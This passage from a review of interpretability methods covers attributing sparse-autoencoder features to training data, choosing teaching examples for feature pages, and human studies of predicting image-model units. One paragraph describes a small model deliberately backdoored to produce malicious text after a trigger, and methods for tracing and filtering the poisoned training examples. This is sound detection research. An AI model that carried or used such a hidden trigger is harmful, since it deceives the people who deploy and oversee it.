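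Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Vector Filter did well on the opinions and the medical advice, which resemble evil text, but sometimes failed completely on the maths. A wrong answer about how many hair clips someone sold has little activation along an "evil" direction, so an activation-based list would not show it, even though training on many such answers can make a model behave worse in general.

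On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, by contrast, Vector Filter gave the best result. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning only on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the model's ability to follow instructions. Activation seems to be a good enough substitute when the text that causes a behaviour also resembles it.

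The main experiments used persona directions. Kowal and colleagues tried dictionary features only in a small model that they had trained to produce malicious text after a trigger. They used dictionaries similar to SAEs to find features that had appeared during this training, then ranked training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking separated examples containing the trigger from ordinary ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, but a planted trigger is far more distinctive than whatever shaped a typical feature.

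### Measuring the effect of one training step

A simpler approach is to train on one example for a single step and see what changes. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this with 200 fine-tuning examples for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. They had first fitted a linear formula that uses 75 SAE features to predict how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't". After each step, they estimated how the features' activations and the probability of refusal had changed on a fixed set of prompts, then calculated how these changes would alter the formula's coefficients.

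One training example taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. It also had an unusually large effect on a feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups, and it weakened the link between refusal and a feature for copyright questions. If the page for the religion feature listed influential examples, the warthog example could well be among them, and a reader would probably see no connection.

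An example can also change how the model uses a feature without changing what activates it. Training examples with refusals and those with helpful answers changed the religion feature's activation by about the same amount, but the refusals did more to strengthen the feature's link with refusal because they had a larger effect on the model's output. A dashboard would have to show which change it measures.

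The linear formula is a rough model of refusal. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 64% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% to 68% for always guessing the more common outcome. Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model after removing examples whose main effect seemed to fall on the wrong features. When a person reviewed the flagged examples, accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, a gain of nine correct answers. Automatic removal added one correct answer. They acknowledge that they need a comparison with random removal, since a smaller or differently balanced dataset could have produced the same gain.

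### The two origins of an SAE feature

The model's training data determines its internal states, and the SAE's training data affects which directions the dictionary uses to describe them. An SAE trained only on software manuals might have separate features for bash and zsh but none for the word "shell" in general, even though the model hadn't changed.

The methods above trace different parts of this history. Chen and colleagues suggest calculating influence for SAE features through each feature's own weights in the SAE, which would show how text shapes the dictionary. Concept Influence keeps the direction fixed and calculates influence through the language model's weights. Two panels of "influential examples" for the same feature could therefore show different kinds of influence.

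Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on the amount of data used to train it. They trained SAEs on a model's internal states for 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. An SAE has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for adding it to the reconstruction. The researchers matched features between the two SAEs using each direction separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The table shows the percentage of shared features for two types of SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B.

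| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Two dictionaries can perform similarly without containing the same features. The smaller runs reconstructed the model's states nearly as well as the reference SAE. But in one pair of moderately similar features, the one from the smaller run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

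The data used to train an SAE can also affect how easy its features are to explain. When Ghosh and colleagues chose training states that were far apart instead of drawing them at random, automatic explanations of the features scored higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

Some of the differences between dictionaries may be due to chance. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. So it makes sense to check whether a feature reappears in a second dictionary before tracing its origins. If it doesn't, its exact form may depend as much on the random starting point as on any training text.

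### Would an influence panel be worth the space?

A panel of influential examples could help explain why a unit behaves oddly. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many other children. The cause wasn't obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 variables had larger coefficients than the variable for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. A panel might similarly show that a feature's strange response comes from one badly formatted website.

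There is much less reason to think a panel would help readers predict activations. None of these studies asked people to learn what a unit responds to from its influential examples. The encoded colour settings and the warthog story suggest that such examples could confuse readers who expect them to resemble activating text.

Tracing also takes a lot of computing time. Tracing one head took Chen and colleagues 11.6 hours on an A100 graphics processor for the smallest Pythia model and 384 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues report, scoring 10 million examples against one direction would take 135 days with Concept Influence and about a week with Vector Filter. Features in the same layer could share much of the work, but making a separate panel for each of 131,072 features would still be a large project.

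The estimates may not be reliable either. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) explains that the formula assumes a strictly convex loss (one with a single lowest point), which deep networks don't have. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature. With this correction, Koh and Liang's predictions for an image network had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. Kowal and colleagues cite research on language models in which examples with large influence scores barely changed the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that their rankings hardly changed with the random seed. Their retraining experiments are stronger evidence of reliability, but covered only two kinds of head in small models.

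Combining results from several models can reduce the effect of chance. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) trains image classifiers from different random seeds, fits a detector for the same labelled concept to each, and combines the attributions. This would be hard to do for an SAE feature, because another model's dictionary may not contain a matching feature.

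Anyone making a panel also needs the training data. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have published theirs, but most companies that train large models have not. Without that data, an outsider could rank a public corpus by activation, but would only get another list of top-activating examples.

For a general-purpose dashboard with a dozen slots, it seems better to leave out influential training examples and offer them on a separate page for people who need to know where a feature came from. Fine-tuning is the most promising case because the dataset is small and the investigator usually has it. The page should identify the training run and include both examples that strengthened the feature and examples that weakened it. Before changing the data based on this list, investigators should retrain one model without the listed examples and another without the same number of similar examples chosen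 at random, then compare the two.

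## Composing the set with machine teaching

Prototypes, criticisms, near misses and minimal pairs each show a reader something different about a feature, but a dashboard has room for only a few of each. One way to choose the combination is machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows a concept looks for the smallest set of examples from which a particular learner will infer it.

### Two examples instead of 199

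Suppose someone can score texts from 0 to 1 for how technical they are, and a unit is active on every text that scores above some threshold. A reader knows this but not the threshold's value. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* uses a problem like this to compare ways of learning.

With $n$ random texts, the reader can place the threshold between the most technical inactive text and the least technical active one. The texts divide the scale into $n+1$ gaps with an average width of $1/(n+1)$. The threshold is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, so the gap around it has an expected width of about $2/(n+1)$. To narrow it to 0.01, the reader would need about 199 texts. A reader who could choose each text and see whether it activates the unit could halve the gap each time and would need seven texts. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.6 needs only two, an inactive text at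 0.595 and an active one at 0.605.

Top-activating examples do badly on this problem. If the activation rises with the technicality score, the top twelve of 1,000 random texts would all score above roughly 0.988. The reader would learn only that the threshold is below that, so it could be 0.9 or 0.1. Showing additional activating texts would bring the upper limit down towards 0.6, but only a text that doesn't activate the feature can set a lower limit.

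Suppose a learner starts with a list of hypotheses and keeps every one that fits the examples. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labelled examples that leaves only that concept on the list. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) credits the idea to Goldman and Kearns. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) gives a case in which the threshold must be a whole number, so a negative example at 8 and a positive one at 9 are enough. If the threshold can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, no finite set leaves exactly one possibility, and the teacher can only narrow the threshold to a small gap between a negative and a positive example.

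Two examples are enough here only because the reader already knows which scale matters. Real texts differ in thousands of ways, so a reader who didn't know about the technicality score might attribute the difference between the two texts to their length, their topic or a single word. Whoever chooses examples for a feature therefore has to consider which hypotheses readers might have in mind.

### Bayesian teaching

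Readers also tend to find some hypotheses more likely than others, even when all of them fit the examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, proposed a model of teaching that takes this into account. In its usual form, the probability that the teacher picks the set $D$ to teach the hypothesis $h$ is

$$P_T(D\mid h)=\frac{P_L(h\mid D)\,P(D)}{\sum_{D'}P_L(h\mid D')\,P(D')}$$

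Here $P_L(h\mid D)$ is the probability that the learner assigns to $h$ after seeing $D$, and $P(D)$ is any preference the teacher has among sets, for instance for shorter texts. The sum runs over all the sets the teacher could have picked. To find the single best set, one can ignore the sum and maximize the numerator. The teaching dimension is a special case in which the learner's probability for $h$ reaches 1 once the examples have ruled out every alternative. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* reports three experiments, on concepts defined by rules, prototypes and causes, in which the model's predictions fitted the data well.

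Suppose a reader considers two hypotheses about the "shell" feature equally likely. The narrow one is that the feature responds only to the five command-line snippets out of ten, and the broad one is that it responds to all ten. The reader sees three command-line snippets and assumes they are random draws, with replacement, from everything that activates the feature. The chance of drawing these three is (1/5)³ = 1/125 under the narrow hypothesis and (1/10)³ = 1/1,000 under the broad one. The reader therefore gives the narrow hypothesis a probability of 8/9, although it is false.

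Adding more of the top examples makes this worse. With all five command-line snippets, the probability of the narrow hypothesis rises to 32/33. A single seashell snippet would reduce that probability to zero, since a feature for command-line shells couldn't have produced the snippet.

Of the 120 possible sets of three snippets, 110 contain at least one about seashells or artillery, and any of these makes the reader certain of the broad hypothesis. After seeing any of the other ten, the reader gives it a probability of 1/9. If the teacher has no other preference, the formula gives a 1% chance of picking one of those ten sets, compared with 8.3% for a random draw.

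With only two hypotheses, all 110 sets are equally good. Suppose the reader also considers a third, equally likely hypothesis, that the feature responds only to shells in computing and at the seaside, which appear in eight of the ten snippets. Two command-line snippets and a seashell snippet then give the broad hypothesis a probability of only 34%. Replacing the seashell snippet with an artillery snippet raises that probability to 100%. The best set depends on which hypotheses the reader considers, so a teacher who leaves out a plausible one may choose badly.

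### A test with an image classifier

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues tested the method on 631 people. In each of 150 trials, participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as barn and flagpole, and predicted which one an image classifier would choose. They received no feedback. The classifier was wrong in 100 of the trials, so anyone who recognised every object and assumed that the classifier did too would have been right only a third of the time.

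Some participants also saw four example images, two from each category. To choose them, the researchers modeled the participant with a version of the classifier that judged the photograph by its similarity to the four examples. If $f_1$ is how probable the photograph is given the two examples from the category the classifier picked, and $f_2$ is the same for the other category, the model agrees with the classifier with probability $f_1/(f_1+f_2)$. The researchers considered about a million combinations of examples per trial and called a set helpful if this probability was above 0.8. Other participants saw sets whose probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

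The third component was saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. The table compares people who saw only category names with people who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps.

| Trials | Correct predictions, no explanation | Correct predictions, examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

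The examples probably contributed little to the five-point gain. Across all conditions, people who saw examples did not predict significantly better than people who saw none. But the saliency maps improved predictions where the classifier was wrong and worsened them where it was right, which is the pattern in the table.

Among the people who saw examples, helpful sets led to better predictions than evenly spread sets, but only in trials where the classifier was right. The model of the participant predicted that about half of the evenly spread sets would mislead, so this comparison doesn't show how much better helpful examples are than random ones. In a second study, participants slightly preferred helpful sets to random ones, and much more strongly preferred them to misleading ones.

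Yang and colleagues chose new examples for every question, based on the photograph and the classifier's answer to it, whereas a feature's page has to serve for every text a reader might ask about. If tailored examples had only a modest effect, a fixed set could easily have a smaller one. But the participants already knew what barns and flagpoles look like, and examples helped most with unfamiliar categories when the classifier was right. Examples may therefore help more on a feature's page, where the reader usually doesn't know the concept yet.

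### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Experts with time can apparently learn unfamiliar machine concepts from a few examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Each concept was a direction in one layer of AlphaZero's network, much like the direction of an SAE feature. The researchers looked for directions along which the program's preferred line of play always scored at least as high as inferior lines it had considered. A concept's prototypes were other positions where this was also true.

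Before involving people, Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose versions that picked the same move as the final program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained them on some of its prototypes and tested them on the rest. Versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and a test for novelty removed 27.1% of those left. The grandmasters therefore saw only a small selection of the candidate concepts, and a typical SAE feature might be harder to teach.

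Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried to solve four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines of play for those puzzles, and then tried four new ones. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and they randomly chose which puzzles came before the study phase and which came after. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the number of puzzles each grandmaster solved.

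| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. This looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice the corrected error, so luck with the puzzles is unlikely to explain all of it.

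The study had no control group of grandmasters, so it is unclear what they learned. They may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have noticed that AlphaZero tends to play slow, counterintuitive moves and started looking for such moves everywhere. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it, and they call the result a proof of concept. The result supports the claim that experts can get better at predicting a program's choices after studying a few of its positions, but it doesn't show that the selected positions taught the grandmasters more than random positions from AlphaZero's games would have. Schut and colleagues made that comparison only for earlier versions of AlphaZero.

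The grandmasters studied different concepts, so an easy control would have been to have each one also solve puzzles for a concept that only another grandmaster had studied. A general change in style would have raised scores on both sets of puzzles, while learning a specific concept would have raised only the score for the concept studied.

One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues think this concept may need more examples than the four positions in the lesson.

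### Teaching a concept that nobody can describe

The teacher in the threshold example knew that the answer was 0.6, but someone choosing examples for a feature has only its measured activations. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* illustrates this situation with a person who recognises the information they want from a web page but couldn't write the program to extract it. Such a teacher can judge a set of examples by how many mistakes the learner makes on other inputs, without having to describe the concept.

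In the threshold example, a teacher who didn't know the threshold could find it by measuring seven texts. The teacher would then need to show the reader only two of them, the last inactive text and the last active one, for the reader to learn the same threshold.

Ordinary text has no single scale to search along, but the same approach works with a list of rival descriptions:

1. Collect candidate texts, including prototypes, criticisms, near misses and edited sentences, and measure the activation on each.
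2. Write down the descriptions that a reader might form from the most obvious examples.
3. Work out what each description implies for each candidate text, and mark the texts where it is wrong.
4. Choose texts so that every false description is wrong about at least one of them.

Finding the fewest texts in the last step is the set cover problem described earlier. A greedy search that starts with the text that contradicts the most descriptions usually does well enough.

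Like editing, this procedure tests only the descriptions that someone has thought of. If the "shell" feature were also active on "shelling peas", but no candidate text contained the phrase, readers would come away confident in an incomplete description. Some candidate texts should therefore come from a random sample of the text that activates the feature, including weak activations, because a person who starts from a description will mostly think of texts related to it.

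### When the reader's expectations are unknown

A teacher also needs to know how the learner draws conclusions from examples. The overview gives the example of a learner that estimates the slope of a line from one point, using the formula $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$. The constant $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards zero. To teach a slope of 1 to a learner with $\lambda = 1$, the teacher can show the point $x = 1$, $y = 2$, which is deliberately too high. If the learner's constant is actually 2, the estimate is 2/3. A page about a feature has to print the true activations, so it can't exaggerate them to compensate for a reader's habits, but the choice of texts can still fail if it relies on a wrong assumption about those habits.

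According to *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, every method of choosing examples assumes something about the reader, and a wrong assumption leads to confusing explanations. MMD-critic assumes that readers will imagine the whole collection as a mixture of the prototypes. A list of top-activating examples would suit only readers who can infer the weakly activating examples from the strong ones.

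The effect of an example depends less on the reader's expectations when it contradicts a false description than when it only makes the description less likely. One seashell snippet rules out "command-line shells" for anyone who takes the snippet at face value, however sure they were beforehand. But people may dismiss a single odd example as noise. Suppose a programmer starts out 95% sure of the narrow hypothesis and believes that 5% of the snippets on any page are strays. Under the narrow hypothesis, each command-line snippet has a probability of 0.95/5 = 0.19, and each of the other five has a probability of 0.05/5 = 0.01. Under the broad hypothesis, every snippet has a probability of 0.1.

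- Two command-line snippets and one seashell multiply the odds of the narrow hypothesis by 1.9 × 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.361. The programmer is still 87% sure of it.
- With two artillery snippets added, the odds are multiplied by 0.00361 in total, and the programmer's confidence drops to 6%.

A reader with strong expectations therefore needs several examples that contradict them, preferably in different ways. For a page that serves many readers, the overview distinguishes between optimising for the average reader and for the worst one. Planning for the worst reader seems better for a public dashboard, since the extra examples take an open-minded reader only a little time. A teacher can also test a few readers on new texts and revise the page based on their mistakes.

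### A page of twelve texts

The table shows a possible page for the "shell" feature, with three prototypes, two criticisms, three near misses and two minimal pairs. The prototypes are the ones the greedy search picked when it weighted each snippet by its activation. The last four sentences and their activations are invented, like the rest of the example. For each text, the right-hand column gives a false description that the text contradicts. The page would leave this column out.

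| Label on the page | Text | Activation | False description it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Open a shell and type the following command. | 9.8 | – |
| Similar but inactive | Open a terminal and type the following command. | 0 | "words for a command-line window" |
| Typical | The script runs in any POSIX shell. | 9.5 | "instructions to type something" |
| Similar but inactive | The script runs in any Python interpreter. | 0 | "text about running scripts" |
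| Typical | He picked up a pink shell on the beach. | 6.2 | "command-line shells" |
| Similar but inactive | He hid the money in a shell company. | 0 | "the word 'shell' in any sense" |
| Less typical | A mortar shell landed near the bridge. | 3.4 | "shells in computing and at the seaside" |
| Less typical | The gun crew loaded another shell. | 2.9 | "no weapons except mortars" |
| One word changed (A) | The programmer opened the shell. | 9.0 | – |
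| One word changed (A) | The diver opened the shell. | 6.0 | "equally strong in every setting" |
| One word changed (B) | She kept her earrings in a shell. | 5.6 | – |
| One word changed (B) | She kept her savings in a shell. | 0 | "'shell', except in 'shell company'" |

A reader who studied all twelve examples should describe the feature as something like "the word 'shell', most strongly in computing, but not after words about money". Pair A shows that the setting affects how strongly the feature activates even when the rest of the sentence stays the same. The set includes Pair B because the shell company sentence matches its neighbour only loosely, and a reader might otherwise think that the phrase "shell company" is the only exception. In both pairs, the changed word comes before "shell" because a left-to-right model can't use later words when it processes "shell".

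Both criticisms are about artillery, since readers could dismiss a single artillery sentence as an accident. MMD-critic's diversity term would have discouraged this choice.

Applying the teaching dimension strictly would give a much smaller set. A perfectly logical reader who considered only the correct description and the nine false ones in the table would need three texts: the first prototype, the gun crew and the savings. The gun crew sentence alone contradicts six of the nine. But those three sentences would baffle most people, because they wouldn't show what is typical, and they might not contradict a false description that isn't in the table. The other nine texts are for readers who reason less strictly or who think of descriptions outside the table.

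### The order and the labels

The page starts with the clearest case because readers need a rough idea of the feature before they can understand its limits. The overview provides some support for this order. It reports that the perceptron, a simple learning algorithm, learns faster when examples far from the boundary come first. Order may matter less for people, who can look back over the whole page, than for an algorithm that processes one example at a time.

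Because each near miss stays next to the snippet it resembles, the order is not quite a strict progression from easy to hard. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found that people teaching regular expressions (patterns that a string of characters may or may not match) also gave examples in clusters, which could greatly help a learner. The criticisms come next, since "less typical" means little until readers know what is typical. The minimal pairs come last because they answer questions readers may have about the texts above them, such as why the activations differ so much.

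The labels use everyday words because few visitors will know what "prototype" and "criticism" mean in this field. The page should print each text's activation and each meaning's share of the activating text. The share matters because two of the five corpus snippets that activate the feature are about artillery, which makes up only 20% of the activating text. The page should also mark the sentences that a researcher wrote, so that nobody takes the savings sentence as evidence of what the corpus contains.

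Whether to name the meanings ("command line", "seashell", "artillery") is harder to decide. Yang and colleagues found that real category names led to slightly better predictions than "Category A" and "Category B". But those names came from the categories the classifier was trained to use, while the names of a feature's meanings are somebody's interpretation. A page could hide the names until the reader has tried to describe the feature.

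### Why readers need to know how the examples were chosen

The same three command-line snippets can justify very different conclusions, depending on how the reader thinks they got onto the page.

| What the reader believes about the three snippets | Probability of the narrow hypothesis |
|---|---|
| They are the three highest activations, and a feature for any shell would respond most strongly in computing | 1/2 |
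| They are a random sample of activating text | 8/9 |
| A helpful teacher chose them | 100/101 |

In the first row, both hypotheses predict the same top three, so the snippets provide no evidence either way. The last row follows from the teacher's formula. If the narrow hypothesis is true, the teacher has only ten sets to choose from, so each has a probability of 1/10. Under the broad hypothesis, each of those ten sets has a probability of 1/1,000, because a helpful teacher would almost always include a seashell or artillery snippet. The reader therefore treats the absence of such snippets as strong evidence that they don't activate the feature.

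This reasoning is sound when someone has chosen the examples to teach, and the overview notes that learners who know the teacher's strategy can need fewer of them. But it badly misleads readers who mistake an ordinary list of top activations for a careful selection. Good teaching also has a drawback. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe how instruction helps children learn the material quickly but limits the range of hypotheses they consider. Readers of a well-made page might likewise stop looking for meanings that its maker missed.

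A short notice at the top of the page would reduce both risks:

> A program and a researcher chose these twelve texts, rather than sampling them at random, to show what activates this feature and what doesn't. The "typical" texts represent the passages that account for most of the feature's total activation. The "less typical" texts also activate it but differ from the typical ones. The "similar but inactive" texts come from the same corpus. A researcher wrote the sentences with one word changed. The feature may also respond to things nobody has tested.

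Next to the notice, the page could link to a random sample of text that activates the feature, so a doubtful reader can look for a meaning the twelve texts leave out.

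## Testing whether people can predict a unit from its examples

Only an experiment could show whether readers learn more from a page like the twelve "shell" texts than from an ordinary list of top activations, and no one has run one yet. But since 2020, researchers have tested how well people can predict how units in image models respond after seeing example images.

### The forced choice

The line of work began with Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They studied GoogLeNet, an early image classifier, and treated each of its channels as a unit. A channel applies the same filter at every position in an image, and the researchers took the average over all positions as its activation. A trial had four steps:

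1. The participant saw reference images for one unit. In the fullest version, nine maximal images (those with very high activations) were on the right of the screen and nine minimal images (those with very low ones) on the left.
2. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range.
3. The participant clicked on the photograph they expected to activate the unit more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
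4. The screen showed the correct answer.

The participant had to choose one of the two, so guessing would give 50%.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how well synthetic images explain a unit. A program makes these by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation as far as it can. Photographs were only meant as a baseline. Ten people who already knew about neural networks answered questions on 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. With no reference images, they did little better than guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

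A second experiment covered 80 units and had 23 participants, 13 of them without a background in the field. The experts did no better than the others. Participants saw four kinds of display: one maximal image, one maximal and one minimal, nine maximal, and nine of each. With photographs, accuracy rose from 73% for the single maximal image to 91% for nine of each. With synthetic images, it rose from about 65% to 72%. Showing more images and adding minimal ones both tended to help, and photographs did better than synthetic images in all four displays. The 18-point rise for photographs can't all be due to the minimal images, since the fullest display also had eight more maximal ones.

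Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could because they wanted an upper limit on how much people could learn from the images. They drew both the correct answer and the maximal references from the 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most. The 92% accuracy shows that people who have seen nine images that strongly activate a unit can usually recognise another.

A test like this can't distinguish a good description from one that is too narrow. Suppose the references for the "shell" feature are snippets 1 to 4 and four recipes, and the test pairs snippet 5 with a fifth recipe. Readers who think the feature responds to command-line shells, to Unix administration or to computing in general will all correctly choose snippet 5, even though none of them would expect the feature to activate on the hermit crab.

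### Knowing what drives a unit

People can also recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without knowing which part of the image matters. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Its top examples will be photographs of dogs, so someone who thinks it responds to dogs, fur or wet noses will still pick the right test photograph. The two test photographs differ in so many ways that nearly any property the top examples share will give the right answer.

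In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test in which most of these clues are useless. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square hiding a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the photograph shows a dog, both copies show the same dog against the same background, so participants need to know which part of the dog activates the unit, not just that it responds to dogs.

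The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 250 who passed their quality checks. Each person saw one kind of reference image and answered questions about 18 units.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | about 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important part | 66–67% |

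Examples of any kind added only about seven points in the occlusion test, compared with around 40 in the recognition test. Some of the difference is because participants in the occlusion test can assume, without any examples, that the main object matters more than the sky. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object hidden would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. People who saw examples scored only about four points higher than either rule. Carelessness can't explain much of the result, because two of the researchers took the test and scored between one and six points higher than the crowd workers.

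The test may still underestimate what people had learned. Each square covered 16% of the image, enough to hide a dog's eyes and nose together, and sometimes the activation differed little between the two positions. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. Accuracy also varied a lot between units. It was high for one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and below 50% for another.

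The blurred photographs are the closest equivalent to the marked tokens on a text dashboard, because they show which part of each example activates the unit most. Discouragingly, they didn't raise accuracy above that of ordinary photographs. But participants never saw a reference image with something removed, along with the unit's remaining activation. Such minimal pairs would provide exactly the information the test requires.

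### Newer models and less extreme photographs

The early experiments covered a single network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the recognition test to 767 units from nine models. They recruited more than 1,900 crowd workers and kept 76,000 answers after quality checks. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) and 89 million, and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images.

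Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. With photographs as references, people were right around 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. No model's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's, and the units of two of the newest kinds of model, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did wherever the researchers compared them.

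In the second part of the study, which matters more to someone choosing examples, the researchers took the test photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range. They kept the same reference images and tested two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version trained on captioned images. In the original test, the maximal references and the correct answers all came from the 200 photographs, out of about 1.28 million, that activated the unit most strongly. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but about 12,800 others activate it more strongly.

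This change made accuracy fall steeply. People did hardly better than guessing with synthetic references. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply when the test photographs came from the 99th percentile, and further when they came from the 95th. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder one, so a high score at the extreme is weak evidence of how well people can predict a unit across the rest of its range.

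Paulo and colleagues found a similar result with language models. When the models based their explanations only on top examples, the explanations were less useful for recognising weakly activating texts. People seem to have the same difficulty, and it begins much nearer the top of the activation range than one might expect.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to another further down, people could not have learned from the references what to look for in the test photographs. They looked at the activations of 15 units, found that each unit's distribution had a single smooth peak, and concluded that units were probably responding to the same thing in the test photographs as in the references. This isn't strong evidence, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which wasn't one of the two models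 in the harder test. A single peak is also compatible with several meanings. If two meanings are equally common and their activations follow normal curves of the same width, the combined curve has one peak when the averages are no more than two standard deviations apart.

If the units do have other meanings at lower activations, that would be a reason to change the references rather than the test. A follow-up experiment could replace some of the top photographs with others from around the 99th and 95th percentiles and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. The researchers used the same references at every level of difficulty, so their results can't show whether this would help.

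### Getting the answer by elimination

Some participants in the 2020 study said they often chose by elimination. If one of the two test photographs clearly belonged with the minimal images, they could choose the other without knowing what the unit responded to. These comments prompted Borowski and colleagues to run their second experiment, in which some displays had no minimal images.

In May 2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people could do by elimination alone. The study repeated the 2023 test on two of the same models. It kept the minimal images but replaced the maximal ones with photographs from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. In one example, the minimal images and one of the test photographs both include corn. A participant can correctly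 reject that photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

If the test measured only knowledge of what activates a unit, people should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 58.1% to 62.0%. For a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials, with an interval from 51.3% to 55.9%. (These intervals treat all the answers as independent, although each person gave 40, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger. This matters most for ViT-B/32, where the lower limit is close to 50%.)

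The two models' different baselines make their original scores hard to compare. In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's new baseline from its score and conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50's higher baseline also leaves it less room for improvement, and dividing each model's gain over its baseline by the room available makes the two almost equal.

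| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain from the maximal images | 23 points | 26 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The safest conclusion is that the test can't rank these two models.

The baselines also don't show exactly how much people relied on elimination in the original test. Someone with nine clear maximal images may hardly look at the minimal ones, in which case elimination contributed less than ten points for ResNet-50. But the middle-ranked photographs that replaced the maximal images may have misled people who tried to find a pattern in them, so minimal images might be more informative by themselves than the 60.0% suggests. Showing people only minimal images would settle this, but none of these studies did so.

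### Pointing and describing

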